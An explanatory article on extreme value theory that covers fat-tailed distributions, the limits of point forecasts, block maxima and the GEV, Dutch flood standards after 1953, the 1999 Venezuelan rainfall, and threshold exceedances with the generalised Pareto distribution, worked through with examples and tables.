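# Extreme value theory for rare large losses, and why it does not supply ordinary point forecasts

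## Fat tails and what a point forecast predicts

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity, such as the highest flood in a century, the costliest claim an insurer pays, or the deadliest epidemic. Most statistical methods and forecasts concern typical values, but some decisions depend on extreme ones. The Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, and Dutch engineers use extreme value theory to estimate them, as Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo note in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020).

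The same three authors go further, arguing that a forecaster should study the tail instead of predicting a single number when the largest values of a quantity dwarf all the rest. How sound that advice is depends on how quickly the probability of very large values falls and on which single number the forecaster would predict.

### Survival functions and tail exponents

The survival function of an uncertain quantity X, S(x) = P(X > x), is the probability that X exceeds a given value x. If a loss has a 2% chance of exceeding €1 million, then S(1 million) = 0.02. The function falls as x rises, and the tail of the distribution is the region where S(x) is small.

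A quantity has a fat tail when its survival function falls roughly as a power of x:

S(x) = L(x) · x^(−α)

Here L is a "slowly varying" function, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any positive t. Far out in the tail, the rate at which the probability falls therefore depends almost entirely on the power. The number α is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, the power law holds exactly above some minimum value θ, so S(x) = (θ/x)^α. Doubling x then multiplies the probability by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value. With α = 2, a loss above €20 million is a quarter as likely as a loss above €10 million, and a loss above €2 billion is a quarter as likely as one above €1 billion.

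The p-th moment of a fat-tailed quantity X, which is the mean of X^p, is finite only if the tail exponent α exceeds p. The first moment is the ordinary mean, and the variance requires the second. The Pareto distribution with minimum 1 shows why the condition holds. Its density is α·x^(−α−1), so its p-th moment is α times the integral of x^(p−α−1) from 1 to infinity. That integral converges only when p is less than α, and the moment then equals α/(α − p). The mean is therefore α/(α − 1) when α exceeds 1, which is 1.5 for α = 3, 11 for α = 1.1 and 101 for α = 1.01. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

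A simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of 1/U, where U is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any x above 1, 1/U exceeds x exactly when U is below 1/x, which happens with probability 1/x, so 1/U follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Chen and Wang also collect tail exponents estimated from real data: 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and close to 1 for the sizes of cities. Financial returns, by contrast, typically have a finite mean, and their moments become infinite only around the fourth or fifth.

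The range of exponents for earthquake losses includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold that determines whether a mean exists, and data do not always show which side a quantity's exponent is on. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, one analysis in Chen and Wang's survey found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level.

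Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models fit many data sets better than the alternatives, even though no real loss can exceed the money in the world. Every finite sample has a finite average, so a finite average in the data is not evidence against these models. The relevant evidence is whether the average settles as the sample grows. A modeller can always get a finite mean by imposing an upper limit on losses, but that mean may depend on the limit chosen.

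### Normal, lognormal and Pareto

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the standard example of a thin tail. The probability of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135, and for six standard deviations it is about one in a billion. Two independent three-deviation events are therefore more than 1,800 times as likely as a single event of twice the size. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates this with heights. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each.

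With wealth, by contrast, if two random people together own $36 million, the most likely split, according to Taleb, is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Suppose X follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, and consider the level it exceeds with the same probability as before, 0.00135. The probability that X exceeds twice that level is half as large, 0.000675, which is about 370 times the probability that two independent values both exceed the original level. An exceptional total here usually comes from one large value, rather than from several contributors as it usually does with thin tails.

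The lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, sits between these two. All its moments are finite, and far enough out its survival function falls faster than any power, so it has no fat tail in the sense defined above. At high variance, however, it can look very much like a fat-tailed distribution. Taleb and colleagues plot a high-variance lognormal in which 85% of values lie below the mean and half lie below 13% of it. A standard deviation of about 2 for the logarithm gives roughly these proportions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the median would be 99.5% of the mean and the skew would be hard to notice. Taleb therefore warns against taking comfort from finding that some data are lognormal and not Pareto, because at high variance the practical difficulties are similar.

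The mean of a Pareto distribution can lie even further into the tail. The version that matches the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, has a tail exponent α of about 1.13. Its mean is 8.7 times its minimum, and more than nine in ten values lie below the mean (Taleb puts the share at 92%). As α falls towards 1, the share of values below the mean approaches 100%.

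### How uncertain growth makes a fat tail

A power law can arise from a growth rate whose own distribution is quite well behaved. Epidemics and investments grow by multiplication, and the usual model for such growth is X = X₀·e^(rt), where X is the size after time t, X₀ is the starting size and r is the average growth rate over that time. If the starting size and the time are both 1, then X = e^r. If r is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability that r exceeds a value s is e^(−λs), and the mean and standard deviation of r are both 1/λ.

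The size X exceeds x exactly when r exceeds the logarithm of x. Hence

P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ), for x of 1 or more.

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent λ. Greater uncertainty about growth means a smaller λ, and so a fatter tail in size. Taleb and colleagues use λ = 1/2, for which the mean of r is 2 but the mean of X is infinite. The median growth rate is about 1.4, which corresponds to a size of 4. One time in a hundred, r exceeds 9.2 and X exceeds 10,000. One time in a thousand, r exceeds 13.8 and X exceeds 1,000,000. In their simulation of a million draws, the kurtosis (a measure of the weight of extreme values, equal to 3 for the normal distribution) was 9 for the growth rates and about a million for the sizes, because a single draw far outweighed all the others.

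The derivation depends on the exponential shape of r's distribution, because uncertainty about r does not by itself give X a power-law tail. If r is normal, then e^r is lognormal and all its moments are finite. If r has an upper limit, so does X. Taleb starts with death tolls that appear to follow a power law and infers that the growth rate must be exponentially distributed. The model explains how a small error in a growth rate can become an enormous error in a size, but whether a particular quantity has a fat tail is an empirical question.

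### One number out of a distribution

The distribution of a future quantity X gives the probability of every range of outcomes, and a point forecast condenses it to one number. The best number depends on the penalty for error, as Stephan Kolassa explains in his section of *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), an encyclopedic review of the field with eighty authors. The mean minimises the expected squared error, while the median, the value that X is as likely to exceed as not, minimises the expected absolute error. A forecaster who wants some other quantile, such as the value that X exceeds with probability 10%, can use the "pinball loss", which penalises forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates.

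The mean and median are the same for a symmetric distribution such as the normal, but for a skewed distribution, the choice between them can change which forecaster is judged best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters predicting it a day ahead. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean for the day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician. The optimist had the lowest average error relative to the forecast.

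The statistician's only mistake was to forecast the mean when the scoring favored a different feature of the distribution. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but also knew the error measure in advance and chose forecasts to suit it, cut the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either disclose the error measure beforehand or name the feature wanted, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Forecasters told only to "predict" may report different features of the same distribution, and those answers can't be compared.

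A forecaster who chooses the mean must then estimate it, commonly by averaging past observations. The law of large numbers justifies this when the observations are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite mean, because their average then approaches that mean as their number grows. The variance need not be finite. But the law does not specify how quickly the average converges, and when α is only a little above 1, convergence can take far more data than anyone will ever have. When α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean for the average to approach.

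### What a risk manager asks for

Banks and insurers want to know how severe a bad outcome would be. The mean loss is a poor guide to that, even when it exists, so they commonly use two other quantities. Value at risk is a high quantile of the loss distribution, such as the loss that a portfolio has a 1% probability of exceeding over a given period. Expected shortfall is the average loss when losses exceed the value at risk. *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gives definitions that are the same in substance.

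Value at risk marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but does not measure how large the losses beyond that point are. The Basel Committee (2016) therefore moved from value at risk to expected shortfall in its revised market risk rules, to capture what it called "tail risk". Under the current text from the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own models calculate expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. However, the European Commission has delayed the new framework by three years, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

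How much the change matters depends on the tail. For a normal distribution with mean zero, expected shortfall at the 2.5% level is about 1.2 times the value at risk. For a Pareto distribution, the ratio is α/(α − 1) at every level, which is 2 when α = 2 and 8.7 for the 80/20 case. The values below, for losses that follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, come from the formulas above.

| Tail exponent α | Median | Mean | Value at risk (1%) | Expected shortfall (1%) |
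|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.13 | 1.85 | 8.7 | 59 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | infinite | 167 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 4 | infinite | 10,000 | infinite |

The medians in the rows for α = 1.13 and α = 0.9 barely differ, and a forecaster who had seen only ordinary losses could easily mistake one distribution for the other. But the mean and the expected shortfall are finite at α = 1.13 and infinite at α = 0.9.

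Pasquale Cirillo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on point forecasts, also wrote section 2.3.22, "Forecasting under fat tails", of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues. Cirillo writes there that when α is 1 or less, one can rely on extreme value theory to understand tail risk but "should refrain from standard forecasting". He gives the same advice for pandemics and wars, whose data look as if the mean were infinite. He also repeats a rule of thumb from Taleb that extends the caution to any quantity with α up to 2.5, because its sample average is too unstable to be of practical use.

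Cirillo does not define standard forecasting. The passage mentions forecasts "about the mean – or another quantity" and its argument relies on the law of large numbers, so the mean is clearly the main target. Medians and other quantiles are also point forecasts, and those in the table are finite at every value of α.

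## Block maxima: the distribution of the largest value in a period

Estimating a quantile beyond every observation requires a rule for extending the tail. After a flood in 1953, the Dutch government decided that the sea dykes should limit the yearly probability of another to 1 in 10,000, but de Haan (2012), in *Introduction extreme value theory (EVT)*, points out that only about 100 years of observations exist. The oldest way to extend the tail is the block maximum method, which keeps only the highest value from each year or other fixed period.

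### The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem

Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution, that F(x) = P(X ≤ x), and that Mₙ is the largest of the draws. The maximum is at most x exactly when every draw is at most x, so

P(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

Further theory is needed because F is always an estimate, and raising it to the power n magnifies its errors. If the true value of F(x) is 0.999, the largest of 365 daily values stays below x with probability 69%. An analyst who estimates F(x) as 0.998 will calculate 48%.

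Extreme value theory avoids the problem by looking for the form that the distribution of Mₙ takes when n is large, whatever F is. Since Mₙ drifts upwards as n grows, one first has to shift and rescale it, using (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ for suitable constants bₙ and aₙ > 0. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett set out in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko proved in full in 1943, concerns the limit of this rescaled maximum. If the limit exists and is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all the probability on a single value, then it is a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reversed Weibull distribution. The generalised extreme value distribution (GEV) joins the three in one formula:

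G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }, wherever the square bracket is positive.

The location parameter μ sets the distribution's position, the scale parameter σ sets its spread, and the shape parameter ξ determines the type of tail. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes its limit as ξ approaches zero, exp{ −exp[−(z − μ)/σ] }.

A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, the limit for fat tails. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent α, dividing the maximum by n^(1/α) is enough:

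P(Mₙ ≤ n^(1/α)·y) = (1 − y^(−α)/n)ⁿ → exp(−y^(−α))

This is a GEV with ξ = 1/α. The typical maximum grows as a power of the number of draws, so when α = 1, doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the typical maximum. The Cauchy distribution and Student's t, a common model for financial returns, also lead to the Fréchet type. The limit has the same tail exponent as the original data, and if ξ is 1 or more, the yearly maximum has an infinite mean too.

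The Gumbel type, with ξ = 0, is the limit for many distributions whose tails fall faster than any power. If S(x) = e^(−x), subtracting ln n from the maximum gives

P(Mₙ ≤ ln n + y) = (1 − e^(−y)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−y))

Here, doubling the number of draws adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the typical maximum, whatever the starting number. The normal, gamma and lognormal distributions belong to this group, though the maxima of a high-variance lognormal can look like Fréchet maxima for any number of draws an analyst is likely to see.

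A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull type, which has a finite upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. For example, the maximum of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls short of 1 by about 1/n. As n grows, the shortfall multiplied by n approaches an exponential distribution, which corresponds to ξ = −1.

The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which suitably rescaled averages of independent draws from any one distribution with finite variance approach a normal distribution. In both cases, many different distributions lead to a small family of limits. But the theorem for maxima only describes the limit if there is one, whereas the central limit theorem guarantees convergence under its conditions. Maxima of Poisson counts have no limit because they keep jumping between whole numbers, and no rescaling smooths the jumps away. Maxima also have no limit when the tail is as fat as S(x)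 = 1/ln x, which falls more slowly than any power.

In another respect the theorem for maxima requires less, since it does not need a finite variance or even a finite mean. The rescaled maxima of a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 still converge, which is why Cirillo can recommend extreme value theory for quantities whose mean he would refuse to forecast. But while a normal limit has only a centre and a spread to estimate, a GEV has a third parameter, ξ, which is the hardest to estimate and matters most far from the data.

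Real observations are rarely independent. Stormy days, for example, tend to follow one another. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, note that the theorem extends to series whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, provided that extremes far apart in time are nearly independent. Clustering of extremes then changes the location and scale of the limiting distribution but not its shape.

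### From yearly maxima to return levels

To apply the theorem, an analyst divides the record into blocks of equal length, usually years, and takes the largest value in each. Sixty years of daily rainfall become sixty numbers. The analyst then treats the limiting distribution as exact for blocks of this length and fits μ, σ and ξ to the maxima. This is often done by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed maxima most probable.

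The fitted distribution yields return levels. The m-year return level z(m) is the value that the maximum of a year exceeds with probability 1/m, so it solves G(z) = 1 − 1/m. Rearranging the GEV formula gives

z(m) = μ + (σ/ξ)·{ [−ln(1 − 1/m)]^(−ξ) − 1 } for ξ ≠ 0

z(m) = μ − σ·ln[−ln(1 − 1/m)] for ξ = 0

Take a location of 50 and a scale of 15, which might be millimetres of rain. For the 1,000-year level, −ln(1 − 1/1000) is 0.0010005, and its logarithm is −6.907. With ξ = 0 the level is 50 + 15 × 6.907, or about 154. With ξ = 0.2, one raises 0.0010005 to the power −0.2, which gives 3.98. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 15/0.2 = 75 gives 223.6, and the level is about 274. The same calculation for other return periods, and for a negative shape, gives these values:

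| Return period (years) | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 77 | 84 | 93 |
| 100 | 95 | 119 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 154 | 274 |
| 10,000 | 113 | 188 | 448 |

The two-year level is the median of the yearly maximum, and the three distributions agree on it to within half a millimetre. At 10,000 years the largest level is four times the smallest. The distribution in the first column has an upper limit of 125 mm. A fifty-year record will typically contain about five maxima above the ten-year level, and most of the information about which distribution applies comes from those few values.

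A property called max-stability justifies extrapolating from fifty years to 10,000. The highest value in a century is also the highest of its ten decade maxima, so a distribution that suits maxima over long periods should keep its form when the period gets longer. The GEV is the only family of distributions that does this. If yearly maxima follow a GEV, the maxima of m-year periods follow another with the same ξ, with location μ + σ(m^ξ − 1)/ξ and scale σ·m^ξ. In the example with ξ = 0.2, the maximum of a decade has a location of 94 and a scale of 24. With ξ = 0, the location rises to 85 and the scale stays at 15. The extrapolation is sound to the extent that yearly blocks are long enough for max-stability to hold.

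A 1,000-year level has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, but it does not predict when that will happen. If the years are independent and conditions do not change, the probability of at least one exceedance is about 5% in fifty years and 63% in a thousand. An exceedance this year leaves next year's probability at 0.1%. The level is also not a forecast of the highest value in the next thousand years, because that value will probably be higher.

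### The Dutch standards after 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dykes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people there. At Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level. Engineers had formerly based dyke heights on the highest flood yet observed plus a margin, usually about half a metre according to *The 1953 Great Flood*, a chapter by Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin. That rule does not give the probability of a flood higher than the dyke, and how safe it makes a dyke depends on how long people have kept records and which floods happened to occur in that time.

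The statistical alternative had been available since 1939, when the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hoek van Holland exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. On logarithmic paper, the points lay close to a straight line. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who advised the government's Delta Committee after the flood, took up this result. A straight line on that paper means an exponential tail, and *Mathematical problems raised by the flood disaster 1953* (van Dantzig, 1954) showed that the yearly maxima then follow what is now called the Gumbel distribution.

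Van Dantzig summarised the slope of the line by a "halving height", the rise in level that halves the probability of exceedance. Using all high tides, it was about 18 centimetres. The highest observations lay somewhat to the right of the line, so van Dantzig and colleagues tried restricting the data to the winter months and to storms that had followed dangerous tracks. The straight line then fitted well, and the halving height rose to about 23 centimetres, with an upper confidence limit of 28.9. Going from a 100-year level to a 10,000-year level takes about 6.6 halvings, or 1.2 metres with a halving height of 18 centimetres, 1.5 with 23 and 1.9 with the upper limit. Restricting the data therefore added about 30 centimetres to the dyke height, and the remaining uncertainty about the slope could add another 40.

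The committee chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 per year for the most exposed areas, which it translated into a level of 5 metres above NAP at Hoek van Holland. Van Dantzig had weighed the cost of building dykes against the losses from a breach and favoured about 6 metres; the most pessimistic combination of assumptions gave 6.73 metres. According to *The 1953 Great Flood*, the committee also agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report to the minister. It avoided phrases such as "once every 125,000 years" because it feared the public would think the country was safe for the next 125,000 years, when the phrase means a probability of 0.0008% in every year.

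The uncertainty it left out was large. The 1993 analysis of the tide record that was for many years the standard for designing coastal defences put the 10,000-year level at Hoek van Holland between 3.1 and 6.9 metres with 95% confidence (de Valk and van den Brink, 2025, *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*). The lower end of that range is below the level the sea reached in 1953.

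Most of this uncertainty comes from the shape parameter, and one remedy is to fix its value instead of estimating it. *Extrapolatie van de waterstand in het Waddengebied* (van den Brink, 2015), a memo for the Dutch authorities, considers fixing it at zero because three-parameter fits leave an undesirably wide range. Along the coast of Holland, this gives nearly the same 10,000-year levels as the official 1985 study. At Harlingen and Delfzijl, on the Wadden Sea in the north, the observations curve downwards, so a straight extrapolation would overshoot them.

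Fixing ξ at zero makes the estimate look more certain than it is, unless there is some reason outside the record to believe that value. There is a fairly good reason for the North Sea, where storm surges are roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, which appears to have a tail with ξ near zero. De Valk and van den Brink instead estimate the shape from more than 8,000 years of simulated weather, and use tide gauges only for location and scale, which take far less data to estimate. They argue that errors in a weather model mostly shift or stretch the distribution of surges and hardly alter its shape. For the level with a return period of 10 million years, their method reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of 2.4 on average across six stations, even after allowing for errors in the model.

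With the shape estimated this way, the 1953 level at Hoek van Holland has a yearly probability of 0.0011, or about once in 900 years. The chance of at least one such level in the 132-year record is 14%, so de Valk and van den Brink do not regard it as an outlier. Earlier estimates from the tide gauge alone gave such a level a higher probability, because this one storm strongly influenced the fitted shape.

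Since January 2017, the legal standards for Dutch flood defences have taken account of the consequences of a flood as well as its probability, as the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision on Flood Risk Management legally embedded* (2016) explains. By 2050, nobody living behind the dykes should face a yearly probability of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000, and the Delta Programme requires more protection where a flood would cause many deaths or great economic damage. On the coast, the resulting limits on flooding range from once in 5,000 years to once in a million. Engineers therefore need water levels for return periods of 10 million years or more, partly because waves can cause a flood when the water is lower. These levels are best read as design values under a model of today's climate.

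### Rain in Venezuela, December 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetía airport, on the Venezuelan coast near Caracas, almost three times the previous daily record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, cite an estimate of 30,000 deaths from the resulting disaster. Simple extreme value methods, applied before the event, had given no particular cause for concern.

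The standard practice was to fit a Gumbel distribution to yearly maxima, which amounts to assuming that ξ = 0. Coles and Pericchi went back to the data from before the storm and changed the analysis in several ways. They let the data determine ξ, allowed for uncertainty in the parameters, used the daily observations available from 1961, and let the tail differ between seasons. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, later checked and extended this work. Their estimates of the return period, all from data that exclude the 1999 storm, are:

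| Model | Estimated return period of the 1999 rainfall (years) |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 2,170,000 |
| GEV, yearly maxima, maximum likelihood | 4,280 |
| GEV, yearly maxima, Bayesian | 660 |
| Daily data, same tail all year, Bayesian | 260 |
| Daily data, two seasons, Bayesian | 131 |

Most of the reduction came from estimating the shape parameter ξ instead of fixing it, which cut the maximum-likelihood estimate by a factor of about 4,000. The Gumbel distribution assumes that ξ is exactly zero, and it gives extreme values so little probability that an event at three times the old record looks almost impossible. An ordinary fit does not show that this conclusion follows from the assumption.

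The further drop from 4,280 years to 660 comes from accounting for uncertainty in the parameters. Maximum likelihood gives one best set of parameters, and the usual calculation uses them as if they were exact. A Bayesian analysis averages the exceedance probability over all plausible sets, weighted by how probable each set is. The two results can differ greatly. In the earlier example with location 50 and scale 15, suppose ξ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. A level of 274 has a yearly exceedance probability of about 1 in 3 million in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so the average is about 1 in 2,000. Using only the midpoint, ξ = 0.1, gives about 1 in 9,300. Uncertainty about the tail raises the estimated probability of extreme events because fatter tails add far more probability than thinner ones remove.

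Under the two-season model, the chance of at least one such day in fifty years is about one in three, compared with about one in 350,000 under the original Gumbel fit. Engineers planning drainage or deciding where people may build would make very different choices depending on which estimate they used.

The analysts chose their improvements after they knew what had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their choices. Coles and Pericchi acknowledge at the start that it is easy to be wise after the event. But the improvements are ordinary good practice and do not depend on the 1999 value. When Sisson and colleagues estimated the number of seasons from the data instead of assuming two, the return period changed only slightly, to 130 years. The data from before the storm gave an 87% probability that there were two seasons, which is consistent with the region's wet and dry periods.

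Similar gaps appear elsewhere in the Caribbean region. In 1998 Hurricane Mitch sent more than double the previous maximum volume of water into Lake Managua, in Nicaragua. Sisson and colleagues estimate a return period of about 824,000 years with a Gumbel fit, 916 with a GEV and 311 with a Bayesian GEV. The estimated shape parameter was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, so zero was about 1.9 standard errors below the estimate.

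For San Juan in Puerto Rico, the shape estimate from 35 yearly maxima was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20, so the data cannot rule out the Gumbel distribution, and no disaster had shown the Gumbel fit to be wrong. Yet the 100-year daily rainfall was 232 millimetres under the Gumbel fit and 416 under the Bayesian GEV, and the 1,000-year figures were 312 and 1,404. Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that defences built to the higher values may be unaffordable, and that hydrologists find the most extreme of them physically unrealistic. Guarding against a Gumbel error can therefore produce design values too high to use, and a short record cannot show how much caution is warranted.

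Yearly maxima of daily rainfall also don't show that heavy rain fell on successive days, which helped make the Venezuelan disaster so deadly. *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* (Coles, Pericchi and Sisson, 2003) points this out, repeats the analysis for rainfall accumulated over several days, and reaches broadly similar conclusions about how foreseeable the event was.

The choice of method still matters a great deal. In October 2024, floods around Valencia, Spain, killed more than 200 people and spread far beyond the area marked on official 500-year flood maps. In *An analysis of return levels of Valencia's 2024 extreme rainfall*, Del Jesus, Navas and Urrea (2025) applied several estimation methods to data from local rain gauges, and their preliminary results vary considerably by method. They recommend presenting a design value as a distribution instead of a single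 number.

### How long a block should be

The theorem describes the limit for infinitely long blocks, but real blocks are finite. If blocks are too short, their maxima include fairly ordinary values that the GEV does not describe well, and the fitted shape reflects those values more than the tail. Longer blocks bring the distribution of the maxima closer to the limiting form but leave fewer maxima to fit. Sisson and colleagues remark that series of yearly maxima are often as short as ten years and rarely longer than fifty.

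Belzile and Davison illustrate the first danger with wind gusts at Cheeseboro, a weather station in southern California. The data are 921 daily maxima from January and 1 February, 1996 to 2026, and the strongest gust was 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the fitted distribution put the strongest gust in fifty years far above 92. With two-day blocks, 92 was close to the median. Longer blocks gave roughly consistent results, with more moderate gusts. The short blocks exaggerated the risk here, but a poor approximation can also understate it.

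The precision lost by using long blocks depends on what the analyst is estimating. Suppose monthly maxima follow a GEV exactly, and the analyst keeps only the largest of every twelve. The confidence interval for ξ becomes about 3.5 times as wide, the square root of twelve, and the interval for the monthly scale parameter about eight times as wide. But the interval for a moderately high quantile, the level that one monthly maximum in twenty exceeds, widens by only about 25 to 45 per cent, because such a level usually lies within the range of the yearly maxima. Belzile and Davison conclude that analysts should use the shortest blocks that give stable results. They propose a test based on max-stability, which checks whether the largest value in each group of blocks is consistent with the GEV fitted to the smaller ones.

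In practice, block length often follows the calendar. Some historical archives contain only yearly maxima, which rules out shorter blocks. Monthly blocks give twelve times as many values, but January and July maxima may follow different distributions, and modelling the seasons offsets some of the benefit of the extra data. Yearly maxima are easier to compare because each year contains a full cycle of seasons, although the Venezuela example shows that pooling the seasons can hide a tail found in only one of them.

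Even a well-chosen block wastes data. If the three worst storms in fifty years all strike in the same winter, the analyst keeps only the largest, along with the small maximum of some calm year. In *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (2017), Dombry and Ferreira derive the bias that finite blocks cause. They find that, once bias and variance are balanced, maximum likelihood is most efficient when applied to all values above a high threshold.

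## Threshold exceedances: the generalised Pareto distribution

An analyst who has every large observation, not only each year's highest, can choose a high threshold u and study the observations that exceed it. This method is often called "peaks over threshold". Insurers usually have the data for it because they record claims one by one. Extreme value theory dealt mainly with block maxima until the early 1970s, when attention turned to exceedances (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*).

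### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

Suppose that a loss X has exceeded u. The excess, X − u, is greater than y with probability S(u + y)/S(u), where S is the survival function. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, showed that for a wide class of distributions this ratio approaches one particular form as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0 wherever the bracket is positive

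The generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) has a shape parameter ξ and a scale parameter σ. When ξ = 0, it becomes the exponential distribution, with survival function e^(−y/σ). The scale depends on the threshold, but the shape does not.

For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the ratio P(X > u + y)/P(X > u) is (1 + y/u)^(−α), so the excess over u follows a GPD exactly, with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the typical excess. For an exponential distribution, the excess has the same distribution at every threshold. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, its excess over u is uniform between 0 and 1 − u, which is a GPD with ξ = −1.

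The theorem holds for the same distributions whose rescaled block maxima converge to a GEV, and ξ is the same in both limits. To see why, write the GEV approximation for the maximum of n draws as F(x)ⁿ ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}, where s is the scale of the GEV. Far out in the tail, F(x) is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to −S(x). Taking logarithms of both sides then gives

S(x) ≈ (1/n)·[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

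Dividing S(u + y) by S(u) cancels n and leaves a GPD with the same ξ and with scale s + ξ(u − μ). Changing the block length alters μ and s but not the GPD, because the two changes offset each other, as *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) points out.

The GPD also keeps its form when the threshold rises. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with scale σ, the excesses over a higher threshold v follow one with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). This property, threshold stability, is the counterpart of max-stability for block maxima. It justifies extending the fitted curve past the largest observation and lets the analyst check whether u is high enough.

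### From the excesses to the tail

The analyst chooses u and fits ξ and σ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. This gives the probability of a very large loss once a loss has exceeded u. Multiplying by the share of observations above u, which is k out of n, gives the tail of the original distribution:

S(x) ≈ (k/n)·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ), for x > u

A separate model covers how often exceedances happen. When many independent observations each have a small probability of exceeding u, the number that do so in a year approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is λ, the number of losses above some higher value x is also Poisson, with mean λ·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). The largest loss of the year is at most x when that number is zero, which has probability

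exp{ −λ·[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

This is a GEV with the same ξ, so exceedances can supply return levels as well.

Setting S(x) equal to a small probability q and solving for x gives the value at risk:

VaR = u + (σ/ξ)·{ [(n/k)·q]^(−ξ) − 1 }

Arian, Poorvasei and colleagues (2020) use this formula for stock market losses in *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans*. Expected shortfall follows from threshold stability. Losses beyond the value at risk have excesses with scale σ + ξ(VaR − u), and the mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ. Adding this mean excess to the value at risk gives

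ES = (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ), for ξ < 1

Dodson states an equivalent formula, with the same condition on ξ, in a university lecture called *Extreme Value Theory*.

Suppose an insurer has recorded 1,000 losses, 50 of them above €10 million, and the fitted scale is €5 million. For the level that a loss exceeds with probability 0.1%, (n/k)·q is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. If ξ is 0.5, then 0.02^(−0.5) is 7.07. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 5/0.5 gives 60.7, and adding the €10 million threshold gives a value at risk of about €71 million. The expected shortfall is (70.7 + 5 − 5)/0.5, or about €141 million. If ξ is 0.7, the same steps give about €113 million and €371 million. The table shows results for other values of ξ, with the same threshold, scale and number of exceedances.

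| Shape ξ | Tail exponent α | Value at risk, 99.9% (€ million) | Expected shortfall, 99.9% (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 71 | 141 |
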